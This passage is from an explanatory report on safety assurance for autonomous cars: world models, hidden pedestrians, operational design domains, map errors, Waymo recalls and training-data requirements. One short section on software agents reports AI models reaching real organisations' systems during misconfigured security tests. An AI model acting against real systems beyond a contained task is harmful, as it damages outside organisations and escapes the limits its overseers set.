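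The car also needs a model of itself. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) calls this the car's self-representation, a set of explicit models of its own properties, such as its shape, dynamics and present capabilities. The car may then take only actions that are both permitted by its surroundings and within its capabilities.

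In one example, a sensor fault leaves an automated car at a junction unable to see behind it. The fault has little effect if the car is going straight on, because it can still see every arm of the junction, but it should stop the car from changing lanes. A simple warning that a sensor has failed does not distinguish between these manoeuvres, so a car relying on that warning alone would have to stop needlessly or carry on as though all its usual manoeuvres were still safe.

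Nolte and colleagues argue that a car would have to know its own shape, dynamics and designed capabilities to judge how close it was to the limits of its operating conditions, even if having a spare for every part meant it never had to adapt to a fault. They also consider full duplication unlikely because of its cost and the physical limits of sensors.

Measurements sometimes reflect both the system's condition and its surroundings. The University of York's *Defining understanding requirements* describes an underwater vehicle whose battery readings and rudder angle showed unusual patterns because of strong cross-currents. A system that modelled only the vehicle could easily have attributed these patterns to a fault, which may call for a different response.

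### Why the pavement behind the van must be in the model

A world model that only lists detected objects cannot distinguish pavement hidden behind a van from pavement the car has seen to be empty. The planner would treat both the same, although the hidden pavement calls for a lower speed. Such a model therefore falls short of even the minimal information states a robot needs for its task.

A map divided into small cells can avoid this if each cell can be marked free, occupied or unknown. A laser pulse that hits the van 12 metres away shows that the cells along its path are free and the cell at 12 metres is occupied. It shows nothing about the cells beyond, so they stay unknown. The planner can then use the distance to the edge of the unknown area in the range calculation to choose its speed.

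The model should also include what the system last saw in a hidden area, and when. Suppose the car saw that a six-metre strip of pavement was empty just before a van blocked its view. One second later, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second could have come 1.4 metres in from either end, so the middle 3.2 metres should still be empty. After about 2.1 seconds, someone could be anywhere in the strip. This assumes that nobody can come out of a doorway or the van. This history is of limited help here, because the end of the strip next to the crossing is both the quickest for a newcomer to reach and the most likely place for someone to step out.

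A car that assumed the worst about every hidden area would hardly move on a street full of parked vehicles. Pinto and colleagues review a method that treats the problem as a game in which the car tries to avoid a collision and a hidden road user tries to cause one. Solving the game gives the car a plan that avoids collisions even against the most hostile behaviour the game allows. This plan is stricter than necessary, because real pedestrians do not try to cause collisions, but it is safe without an estimate of how many people are behind vans. A developer who wants the car to drive faster needs such an estimate and must justify it.

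Another research system in the same review sends drivers video from the vehicle ahead that is blocking their view. A parked van with a suitable camera could in principle do the same for a driverless car. The car would still have to mark the pavement as unknown whenever the video was missing.

### Which possible futures matter?

The person behind the van is an example of what Ma and colleagues call a consequential future, a credible possibility that would change whether an action is feasible, acceptable or recoverable. A person there may be much less likely than an empty pavement. Ma and colleagues propose a "risk-informed world model" designed around such possibilities to correct three mismatches between what current models learn and what safe decisions require.

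A network trained to reproduce recordings learns mainly what is common and takes up a large part of the image, even when something rare or small poses a greater risk. In a picture of 512 by 320 pixels, a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 high covers about 0.15% of the area. If training gives every pixel equal weight, the network can leave out that pedestrian with almost no penalty. The Wisconsin researchers had a similar concern, and their training method gives extra weight to the areas that contain other road users. Ma and colleagues suggest also training the network to estimate risk and the room left for recovery.

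Another mismatch is between prediction and intervention, because the car's own actions change what others do. The last concerns time, because a series of decisions can lead to danger even if each is acceptable by itself. A car at the crossing might creep forward half a metre at a time to see past the van and end up blocking the people it was looking for. Ma and colleagues argue that predicting further ahead does not solve this, and that the system must also remember what it did, how others responded and which of its assumptions failed.

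They also propose a test for whether a possible future matters, which is to remove it from the model while keeping the task, the available actions and the safety requirements the same. The possibility matters if removing it changes the decision, the ranking of the actions or the evidence the car needs before it acts.

Suppose that hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down, and that carrying on would hit anyone who stepped out. If there is a 2% chance that someone steps out, carrying on is on average 20 times as bad as slowing down, so the car should slow down. If the model left out this possibility, carrying on would appear to do no harm and the car would choose it, so the hidden person is consequential. A pigeon taking off from the van's roof may be far more likely, but it isn't consequential, because the car would make the same decision if the model left it out.

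Ma and colleagues require the analyst to specify where the probability of a removed possibility goes. Here the 2% went to "nobody steps out". The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of someone stepping out at the front of the van and a 1% chance at the back. If the analyst removes either one, carrying on still has an expected loss of 10 and the car still slows down. Neither possibility passes the test on its own, although the decision depends on the two together. An analyst would need to remove related possibilities as a group, and someone has to decide which ones are related.

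The test also depends on somebody having thought of the possibility beforehand. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot identify a hazard it doesn't represent, however well its probabilities match reality. They want the car to check at run time whether the model's assumptions still hold, and to look again, wait or give up the manoeuvre if they don't. How the car can detect that an assumption has failed is a separate problem.

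Their paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments. It names measures that researchers could use to judge a world model, such as how often the model includes the futures that would change the decision. It does not yet provide evidence that a car designed this way would have fewer collisions.

### Predicting is not the same as intervening

A model may predict recorded traffic well and still be wrong about what happens when the autonomous system controls the car. Suppose developers record 1,000 human drivers, each approaching a person standing at a crossing. 900 drivers slow down, and 100 carry on because the person is talking to a friend and has their back to the road. In one of those 100 cases, the person steps out. A model trained on the recordings could learn that people step out 1% of the time when the car carries on, even though the drivers only carried on when the person was turned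 away from the road.

Suppose a driverless car uses this figure as a reason to carry on past everyone. Most of the people it passes will be waiting to cross, and many may expect it to stop, so the true risk might be 10% or 20%. The prediction was correct for the drivers in the recordings because they had seen something that made carrying on reasonable, but it does not hold for a car that carries on without that reason.

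Ma and colleagues distinguish a model that predicts what tends to follow an action from one that identifies what the action would cause. Driving recordings show only the outcome of the action each driver took. To estimate the effects of other actions, developers need to state their assumptions about cause and effect and, where possible, support them with controlled experiments or interactive simulation. Adding the car's planned path to a network's inputs does not supply this evidence.

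### How faithful are learned world models?

Recordings of ordinary driving have a related weakness, because they contain hardly any collisions. The recorded driver nearly always escapes dangerous situations, so a network can learn that such situations end well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested this on 100 real accidents recorded by dashboard cameras. Two existing networks, Vista and GEM, were given one image from about 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before each collision, together with the car's actual path. They often generated videos in which the collision never happened.

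This could reverse a decision under the scoring rule above. Suppose carrying on scores 0.9 for time margin, progress and comfort, and slowing down scores 0.6. If the video for carrying on shows a collision and *S* falls to 0.1, its total is 0.09 and the car slows down. If the network leaves out the collision, *S* stays at 1 and the car carries on.

The Wisconsin researchers trained their own network on roughly equal parts accident videos and ordinary driving. It generated collisions more faithfully than the existing networks and produced relatively few false collisions on 150 clips of safe driving. Fifty of those clips came from the same collection as the accidents, to check whether the network had simply learned to generate a crash for any footage of that kind. But it had trained on other accidents from this collection, so part of its advantage may come from familiarity with the footage.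 The earliest images are the most important, because a car half a second from a collision is usually too close to stop.

Networks also have trouble predicting the results of actions that careful drivers never take. *ReSim* (2025) reports that networks trained only on expert driving consistently predict safe but inaccurate futures when given risky plans. Its developers added dangerous driving from a simulator to the training data. The Wisconsin researchers directly tested how well their network chose between plans, using 200 difficult scenes in which two driving programs disagreed and only one had a successful plan. Their network picked the better plan more reliably than Vista did. They also applied it to recordings of a pedestrian dummy crossing in front of a research van, but a person drove the van, so the network's choices did not affect what happened.

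Video can look realistic even when its physics is wrong. The Wisconsin network can show vehicles crumpling and the camera shaking after an impact, but the speeds and distances may still be wrong. Comparing predicted positions with actual ones tests at least the motion. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) did this for a learned model using recordings of real traffic, and reported a median error of 0.56 metres in the positions of nearby vehicles after two seconds. The median doesn't show how large the worst errors were, and those are most likely to matter for safety.

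The same experiment compared the learned model with the simple rule that every vehicle keeps its current velocity. The learned model detected 93% of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 10% of safe ones. The simple rule detected about as many dangerous actions but raised false alarms for 17% of safe ones. Adjusted to the learned model's false-alarm rate, it would have detected only 85% of dangerous actions. Learning therefore helped, but much of the ability to predict danger came from elementary physics.

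These rates could still cause problems on the road. If 1 in 1,000 of the actions the car considers is dangerous, a million actions include 1,000 dangerous ones. The model would detect 930 of them and miss 70, while raising 99,900 false alarms about safe actions. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. This may be acceptable if the car usually has another safe action available, but not if it brakes at every alarm. Replayed traffic is also a limited test of how people respond, because the recorded drivers normally repeat what they did, whatever the car being tested does.

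### Learned representations or inspectable ones?

An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data into a driving plan without a list of objects that engineers can read. The failure in Tempe is a good argument for this approach. Uber's engineers had chosen the object classes and the goals that went with them, and the software responded badly to a woman pushing a bicycle because she did not fit those classes. A learned representation does not have to assign her to a class. Supporters also hope that networks trained on large collections of images, text or video will handle unusual events better than a chain of separately designed components.

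Theodoridis and colleagues tested this hope by inserting a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, directly in the car's path. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the plan had to come from the object. The method resembles Ma and colleagues' removal test, applied to what the camera sees. Four of the six systems came from networks trained on images and text, and the other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, were world-action models. The table shows how much the percentage of safe plans rose when the system could see an object that the car would have reached in two seconds.

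| System | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The Alpamayo figures come from 1,045 scenes and the others from a different set of 3,228, each matching the kind of data the system was trained on. Even in the best case, Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, 62% of the plans were unsafe. The objects were easy to see, since an ordinary detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images. There was also enough room to stop. At 40 km/h, the highest speed in the tests, a car covers 22 metres in two seconds and needs about 16 to stop on a dry road. The benchmark scores only one plan, and a real car would make new ones as it came closer, but each delay would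 leave it less room to stop.

The Alpamayo systems also produce a written account of their reasoning. For inserted pedestrians, the account mentioned the hazard, but the plan mostly failed to avoid it. Such an account is of little use in a safety case unless developers can show that the plan depends on it. SimWAM provides even less to inspect, because it predicts video only during training, not while driving.

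In Tempe, by contrast, investigators could trace the failure label by label, and Uber's engineers could identify the rules they had to change. An explicit model also lets developers test understanding separately from deciding, as the York method requires. But a readable model can still be unsafe. Uber's engineers could have found the missing goal for pedestrians by reading their own design before the crash.

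Developers can also correct an end-to-end system. Theodoridis and colleagues used edited scenes to retrain the part of ReCogDrive that produces the plan, and it learned to brake hard. The improvement carried over to new kinds of object and to unedited scenes, and ordinary driving was almost unaffected. This suggests that the network already had much of the information it needed but had not learned to act on it. The result does not show which other hazards the network may react to just as weakly.

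A car can combine both approaches by having a learned system propose a plan and a separate, simpler system check it. Ma and colleagues recommend this kind of division, with a safety filter that can accept, change or reject an action. The NTSB report gives some practical support for it. The car in Tempe was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because its radar might interfere with Uber's. In a reconstruction on a test track, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. However, emergency braking responds to people only after detecting them, so it would not slow the car as it approached a parked van until somebody stepped out from behind the van.

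## What must be known about the place and conditions of operation?

How a system should interpret its surroundings depends partly on where it is. Someone walking beside a city street is probably on the way somewhere, whereas someone walking beside a motorway may have just left a broken-down car. Developers therefore have to decide which places and conditions they are preparing a system for, and find out what is generally true there.

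### Drawing the boundary

For a road vehicle, these places and conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD). According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to the robotaxi company Waymo, an ODD can include limits on weather, location and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) specifies how to write an ODD. Developers describe the conditions using a hierarchy of attributes, from broad headings down to details. These include static attributes, such as junctions, signs and the shape of the road, and dynamic ones, such as weather, light, traffic and data connections. An ODD for the car at the crossing might include mapped city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not snow. It might exclude level crossings and unpaved roads.

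Developers also have to decide whether conditions the ODD doesn't mention count as inside or outside it. If they count as inside, developers who never thought about floods have in effect claimed that the car can handle them. Treating unmentioned conditions as outside avoids this, but the car may then have to stop for harmless conditions that nobody listed.

An ODD often needs limits on combinations of attributes as well as on each attribute separately. According to the stopping calculation, a car that can see 60 metres ahead can safely travel at about 86 km/h on a dry road but only 63 km/h on a slippery one. The ODD therefore has to link speed, visibility and grip.

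ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions the vehicle is likely to meet where someone wants to use it. If a city has ten days of snow a year and the ODD excludes snow, the operator needs a plan for those ten days.

SACE uses the broader term "operational domain model" because SACE also covers robots and other machines. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to first define what the system will do by itself. For example, an office robot might deliver packages autonomously but rely on a person to load them safely. Developers must then show that the system can do its part safely everywhere in the domain. If a self-driving car can't detect approaching traffic in time at even one junction, this claim is false, and the developers must either improve the car or exclude the junction from the domain.

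### How much detail is enough?

Hawkins and colleagues point out that an office robot's domain model should specify what the doors are made of, because some sensors, such as lidar, can't detect a door made of translucent material. If the model just lists "doors", developers could test the robot only on wooden ones, conclude that it can detect any door, and deploy it in a building with glass ones.

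For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues want the model to list children and adults separately. Children are easier to miss behind a parked car, and they may run. In the time a car travelling at 50 km/h takes to stop on a dry road, a walking adult covers about 4 metres, but a child running at 3 metres per second covers more than 8, so the car has to watch a wider strip of pavement for children.

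Too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. Eight attributes with four possible values each give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. If developers split every kind of person into adult and child, and every kind of door into opaque and translucent, the number of combinations rises to 262,144.

Hawkins and colleagues give no formula for choosing the level of detail, and they expect developers to revise it as they learn more. One reasonable rule is to include a distinction if it affects what the sensors can detect, how something may move, how badly someone could be hurt, or what the law requires. For example, the colour of a door usually affects none of these, but drivers may have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights.

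### From conditions to scenarios

The domain model describes conditions, but developers analyse and test scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish a scene, which is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, from a scenario, in which actions and events lead from one scene to the next. For example, a robot in an office corridor that staff also use is a scene, which develops into a scenario if the robot and a member of staff then approach the same corner from opposite directions.

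*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers can derive scenarios from an operational design domain (ODD) by narrowing its ranges. For example, "driving at night in the rain" restricts the time to between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. and the rainfall to more than zero. Engineers call a scenario defined by such ranges a logical scenario. A concrete scenario gives each quantity the starting value a simulator needs to run, such as 10 p.m., 2 millimetres of rain an hour, and a car travelling at 40 km/h, 35 metres from a crossing.

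Five quantities with ten values each give 100,000 concrete scenarios, so developers usually have to choose which ones to test. They can only vary what the domain model includes. If the model has no attribute for street lighting, a program that generates scenarios from it will never produce a crossing with a broken street lamp.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts usually write the ODD early in development. They can often give a range for each attribute, but some relations between attributes, such as those that depend on the weather, are almost impossible to define beforehand, according to Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center. In January 2026, they proposed a method for deriving the ODD from recorded conditions.

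Each record is a set of values, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude. Developers first separate records that belong in the domain from those known to be outside it, and set some of the inside records aside for later. Among the rest, the program merges records that are too close for the recording equipment to distinguish, so a condition recorded a thousand times counts no more than one recorded once. It then centres a bell-shaped function on each remaining record *x*ᵢ. With one attribute, the function is

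*α*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *x*ᵢ)²/(2*s*ᵢ²)).

This equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 further away. The width *s*ᵢ is greater where records are close together and smaller for isolated records, so one unusual record can't bring a large region into the domain. The program combines the functions for all *N* records into an affinity, which measures how strongly a condition belongs to the domain:

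*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*))(1 − *α*₂(*x*))…(1 − *α*_N(*x*)).

A condition has an affinity of about 0.61 if it is one width away from a single record, and about 0.85 if it is one width away from two.

The program next checks the affinity of every record known to be outside the domain. If any affinity exceeds the developers' maximum, the program narrows the function that contributes most to it, and repeats this until none exceeds the maximum. It then uses the records set aside earlier to choose the affinity threshold for belonging to the domain. If the developers accept wrongly excluding 10% of conditions like those recorded, it chooses a threshold that about 10% of these records fail to reach.

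Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records. They scored each result by the area it shared with the true shape, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. For a banana-shaped domain, the method scored 78% and the hull 34%. For a ring, both scored about 90%, but the hull wrongly included the hole, whereas the method's errors were mostly in a thin border around the ring.

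The researchers then applied the method to preliminary versions of two parts of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system under development. They used 622,110 records for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal part. They already knew both domains, so they could check the results on a million test conditions for each part. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were in the domain. But with the 10% limit, it accepted only 59% of the test conditions in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one. The limit applies only to conditions like those in the records, and the records did not cover large parts of either domain.

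In another test, the researchers treated part of the vertical domain as forbidden. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test conditions there. The method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was also given examples of forbidden conditions.

The method did much worse on an artificial domain with five attributes and few records. With its default width setting and a fixed threshold, the overlap with the true domain was less than 3%, while another setting raised it to as much as 59%. This is a serious concern for cars, because a road ODD can have dozens of attributes. The method also assumes that attributes are continuous, and many of these, such as the type of junction, are not.

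Experts can exclude snow before any car has driven in it and take account of a law that no sensor measures. But they may overlook dangerous combinations, since a list of separate ranges allows every combination of the values in them. Records show which combinations occur, but not which ones are safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived domain includes any unsafe condition that was among the inside records and excludes any safe condition that nobody recorded. They have not tested how well the method works with wrongly labelled records or with conditions that change after development.

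The data also depend on what someone chose to record. If nobody noted what the doors were made of, no calculation can distinguish wooden doors from glass ones. Christensen and colleagues intend the method to support experts, not replace them. Developers could compare a domain derived from the data with one written by experts. They would need to test conditions that only the experts included. Recorded conditions that the experts excluded might show that the system was already working outside its intended limits.

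### Facts that the sensors do not supply

Inside its domain, a car still relies on facts that its sensors can't measure, or can't measure early enough. Someone has to supply these facts and keep them up to date.

| Knowledge | Who supplies it | How it goes out of date | What can happen then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | The developer or a mapping company | Roadworks, new signs, altered junctions | The car plans to use a closed lane |
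| Traffic law | Lawmakers; the developer's staff turn it into software | The law changes, or the car moves to another state | The car does something that is legal only elsewhere |
| Local custom | Local drivers, test staff and recordings | Habits change, including as people get used to driverless cars | The car misjudges who will give way |
| Signals from infrastructure | Road authorities | Power cuts, lost connections, late messages | The car waits at a dead traffic light or acts on an old message |
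| Assumptions about other road users | The developer, with help from standards | New kinds of vehicle, such as fast electric scooters | The car leaves too little room |

Developers have to interpret traffic law to convert it into software, because a law may require a driver to take "due care" without giving a speed or distance. Local custom can also conflict with the law, for example if most drivers in a city roll through stop signs, so the car needs information about both.

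When a traffic light fails, a car needs to detect that no lamp is lit and know what drivers must do in that case. In many places, they must treat the junction as if it had stop signs on every side. A car that cannot determine what to do could request help from a remote worker, but a power cut can put hundreds of lights out at once, so many cars may need help at the same time.

### Should a car rely on a detailed map?

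A detailed map gives a car information about things beyond the range of its sensors or behind other vehicles. If a lorry blocks its view of a sign for a pedestrian crossing, the car can still slow down in time. The car can also locate itself by comparing what it detects with landmarks on the map. The map also helps it notice when part of the pavement is hidden, as with the parked van.

A self-driving car's map can contain errors that the car cannot detect from the map alone. Suppose a city has 10,000 mapped stretches of road and each changes in some important way once every five years. About 5.5 stretches change each day. If the developer takes three days to find each change and update the map, about 16 stretches are wrong at any time, and a journey over 50 stretches has about an 8% chance of including one. If updates take one day, the chance is just under 3%. Every car that uses the map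 receives the same errors, so they may all make the same mistake.

Temporary changes are especially hard because a road crew can close a lane overnight. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because, according to NHTSA, a car could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed an update to detect these zones. Faster map updates would help, but the car must also recognise cones and barriers that no map shows.

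Developers who avoid detailed maps save the cost of making and updating them, and can more easily send cars to new places. But their cars must detect crossings and lane markings from the road itself every time, including in rain and behind lorries, which places stricter requirements on the sensors and the world model.

A detailed map seems worth having if the car uses it mainly as a reason for caution. The car should slow down when either the map or the camera shows a crossing, even if the other doesn't. It will sometimes slow for a crossing that no longer exists, but it won't speed across a new one because of an old map. It can still miss a crossing that is both absent from the map and hidden from the camera, so developers still need to update the map quickly.

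### What may others reasonably do?

A car also needs assumptions about how other people will move. IEEE, an international engineering association, compares these with the assumptions human drivers form from daily experience. Its standard IEEE 2846 (2022) defines a minimum set of assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that a vehicle's safety models must consider in common driving scenarios. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the assumptions cover how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles move. They are meant to help the car drive safely without restricting it unnecessarily.

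The RSS formula for a safe following distance includes such an assumption, the hardest braking to expect from the vehicle in front. In the earlier example at 110 km/h, the assumed maximum of 8 m/s² gave a gap of about 40 metres. If the developer assumes 10 m/s² instead, it grows to about 52 metres.

The assumed speed of a pedestrian can also change a decision. Suppose a person is 4 metres to the side of the car's path and 30 metres ahead, and the car is 5 metres long and travelling at 50 km/h. The front of the car reaches that point after about 2.2 seconds and the rear passes it after 2.5. If people walk at no more than 1.4 metres per second, this person can't reach the car's path for about 2.9 seconds, so the car can carry on. But someone hurrying at 2 metres per second would reach the path after 2 seconds, just before the car does. If the developer assumes that people may move at up to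 3 metres per second, the car has to slow down here, and it will also slow down for many people who don't intend to cross.

Someone therefore has to choose the numbers and justify them. In 2024, IEEE added a recommended practice for applying the assumptions, and in 2025 it amended the standard. The recommended practice covers how to decide which assumptions apply, how to update them as a scenario develops, and how to validate their values. IEEE warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. An assumed limit on movement also covers only part of what a driver knows. It can describe how fast a stopped school bus might pull away, but the car also needs to know that children may be crossing in front of the bus.

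### Waymo's cars and school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Drivers generally have to stop and wait until the bus turns off the lights and retracts the sign. In many states, oncoming traffic may continue if a barrier or central strip divides the road. An autonomous car therefore has to detect the bus and also needs information about the local law and the road layout.

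NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a media report about one of its driverless cars. According to the agency's letter, the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near students getting off, and drove away past the bus's stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

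In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software is designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. After this change, when some cars had stopped or slowed for a school bus, the software wrongly determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on to clear its path. Waymo said the sensors were working fully. Making way for a bus is usually sensible, but a car should not drive on to do so while the bus has its stop arm out.

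Waymo changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The company reported 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passings by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which reassured the district about its software updates. In one of these five, a student was still in the road. Waymo only began installing the update on 5 November, so the five cases alone don't show that cars with the new software were still failing.

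An incident on 12 January 2026 is clearer evidence, because Waymo had finished the update by then. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that stopped on an undivided road for an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

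This failure had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall filing. The car had stopped and asked a relevant question, but the human assistant gave it false information. The safety requirements therefore have to cover the assistant too, including what they can see and how often their answers are wrong. The requirements should also account for the difference in harm between a wrong yes, which makes the car wait unnecessarily, and a wrong no, which may lead it to hit a child. Developers could require stronger evidence than one person's answer before the car moves.

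Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. A system that learned only from what drivers did there would learn to break the law. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally when it decided on the recall. Comparing the software with human drivers helps to judge the overall risk, but it doesn't make illegal passing acceptable for the software.

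In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" to assess whether the remedy was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

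The November 2025 remedy evidently did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, though it may have corrected the fault described in the recall filing. Later changes may have worked better. But a lack of citations is incomplete evidence, because schools close for the summer and someone has to notice and report each violation. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. With the same count for the months since March, one could compare failure rates before and after the changes.

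### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles because a car could lose control in such water.

The car already had a warning that should have been enough to make it stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate. On the day of the incident, it began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA said when it acknowledged the recall that the final remedy was still under development.

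Narrowing the domain is a quick way to reduce risk, but the operator then needs reliable weather data and has to know which roads flood. Neither would help if a water main burst on a dry day, so the car still has to respond correctly to the water in front of it.

A camera may show only the surface of the water on a flooded road, but a detailed map that includes the road's height could help the system estimate the depth. Still water is level, so if its edge meets the road at a height of 12 metres and the lowest part of the road is at 11.4 metres, the water there is about 60 centimetres deep. The estimate would be wrong if the flood had washed part of the road away.

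### Software agents

An AI agent that works on computers also needs to know its operating context, and much of that knowledge comes from the people who set up its task. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. The models were told that the work was a contained test, but the environment was connected to real systems. An action that is harmless against a practice target can cause damage outside the test, so the people running an evaluation have to check that the environment is isolated before telling the model that it is.

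## What data must the developers have?

A learned component gets much of its information about its operating context from examples. If developers train a pedestrian detector only on images of sunny streets, it has no examples of what a person looks like in fog. Developers therefore need suitable data to train and test the detector, and later they need records of how it performs on the road.

### Four properties of training and test data

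Under AMLAS, York's guidance on machine learning, developers write requirements for data before they collect any. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties the requirements must cover. Relevance is how well the data represent the surroundings and sensors of the finished system. Completeness is how well the data cover the conditions in which the system has to work. Accuracy concerns errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data, and balance the number of examples of each kind.

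*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets such requirements for a car approaching a crossing on a British road at up to 60 km/h. From 50 metres away, the car's detector must find everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it, and locate them to within 50 centimetres. The researchers chose 50 metres as a comfortable stopping distance for a car that slows by 20 km/h each second. Braking at that rate from 60 km/h takes 25 metres, which leaves 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for the car to react.

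They then compared their requirements with JAAD, a public collection of video recorded from cars.

| Property | Requirement for the crossing detector | How developers can check it | Result for JAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Show crossings of the types found on UK roads, as the car's own camera would see them | Compare the places, crossings and cameras in the recordings with the intended ones | Similar cameras, but the recordings come from North America and Eastern Europe and include no British pelican crossings |
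| Completeness | Cover the weather, light, pedestrians, distances and partly hidden people that the ODD allows | Count the images for each combination of conditions and look for gaps | No fog or running pedestrians, and most people are much closer than 50 metres |
| Accuracy | Label every pedestrian with a box that contains the whole person and is at most 10% too large in any dimension | Have someone else check a random sample of labels | No information on how anyone checked the boxes |
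| Balance | Include comparable numbers of each relevant class and feature | Count examples by class and by feature | Too little information on how often each feature appears |

JAAD was therefore not good enough for this detector, and a developer could have learned this from the table before training anything. Gauerhof and colleagues still consider such collections useful for exploring a problem and refining the requirements.

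The researchers trained a detector on JAAD anyway. Averaged over a range of settings, it missed 29% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels high and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels. These results may not cover the distance that matters. The car's camera produces images 1,280 pixels wide. If its view is 50 degrees wide, a 1.7-metre-tall adult 50 metres away would be about 47 pixels high, which is smaller than any pedestrian in the results.

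Completeness is the hardest property to achieve. In an example about detecting stop signs, Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These make 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, so 20 images of each would be 34,560 images for one type of sign. Developers can leave out combinations that never occur if they explain why. The developers in the example have too few images of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones.

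Developers can balance a data set by removing common examples or merging rare classes. In the stop-sign example, they discard some images of speed-limit signs and combine several rare wildlife-warning signs into one class. The software then can't distinguish a deer sign from a sign for another animal. This doesn't matter if the car would slow down in the same way for both, but it would if the signs called for different actions.

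Even when a data set's classes are the same size, there can be an imbalance within a class. A data set with as many pedestrians as cyclists may contain hardly any wheelchair users. The JAAD data set lacked people with disabilities and had too little variety of skin colour. In medicine, DeepMind trained a model to predict acute kidney injury on the records of patients who were 93.6% male, although hospitals would use such a model for women too.

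### When the labels are wrong

People usually draw the boxes and choose the labels, and their mistakes affect both training and testing. If a labeller leaves someone's arm outside the box, a detector can appear to locate that person to within 50 centimetres when its real error is larger. If the box is much too big, the detector may learn to report free road as occupied.

Missing labels can also make a detector's test result look better than it is. Suppose the test images contain 10,000 pedestrians but the labellers overlooked 200 of them, mostly people in shadow or partly hidden. The detector finds 9,700 of the 9,800 labelled pedestrians, a recall of 99%. If it also misses 150 of the 200 unlabelled ones, it has missed 250 people, but the test counts only 100. The people whom labellers overlook are likely to be difficult for the detector as well, so missing labels tend to inflate the measured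 recall.

A better labelling procedure can help a lot when labels require judgement. Krause and colleagues had three retinal specialists label eye scans. When the specialists discussed their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote, the same model's measured errors fell by 30%. For the crossing detector, written instructions should specify whether someone sitting on the kerb counts as a pedestrian and where the edge of a half-hidden person lies.

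### Keeping the test separate

AMLAS requires three sets of data. Developers train and adjust the model on development data, and use internal test data to choose between candidate models. A separate team should collect the third set, the verification data, and keep it from the developers. No one runs a model on this set until the developers think the model is ready for release.

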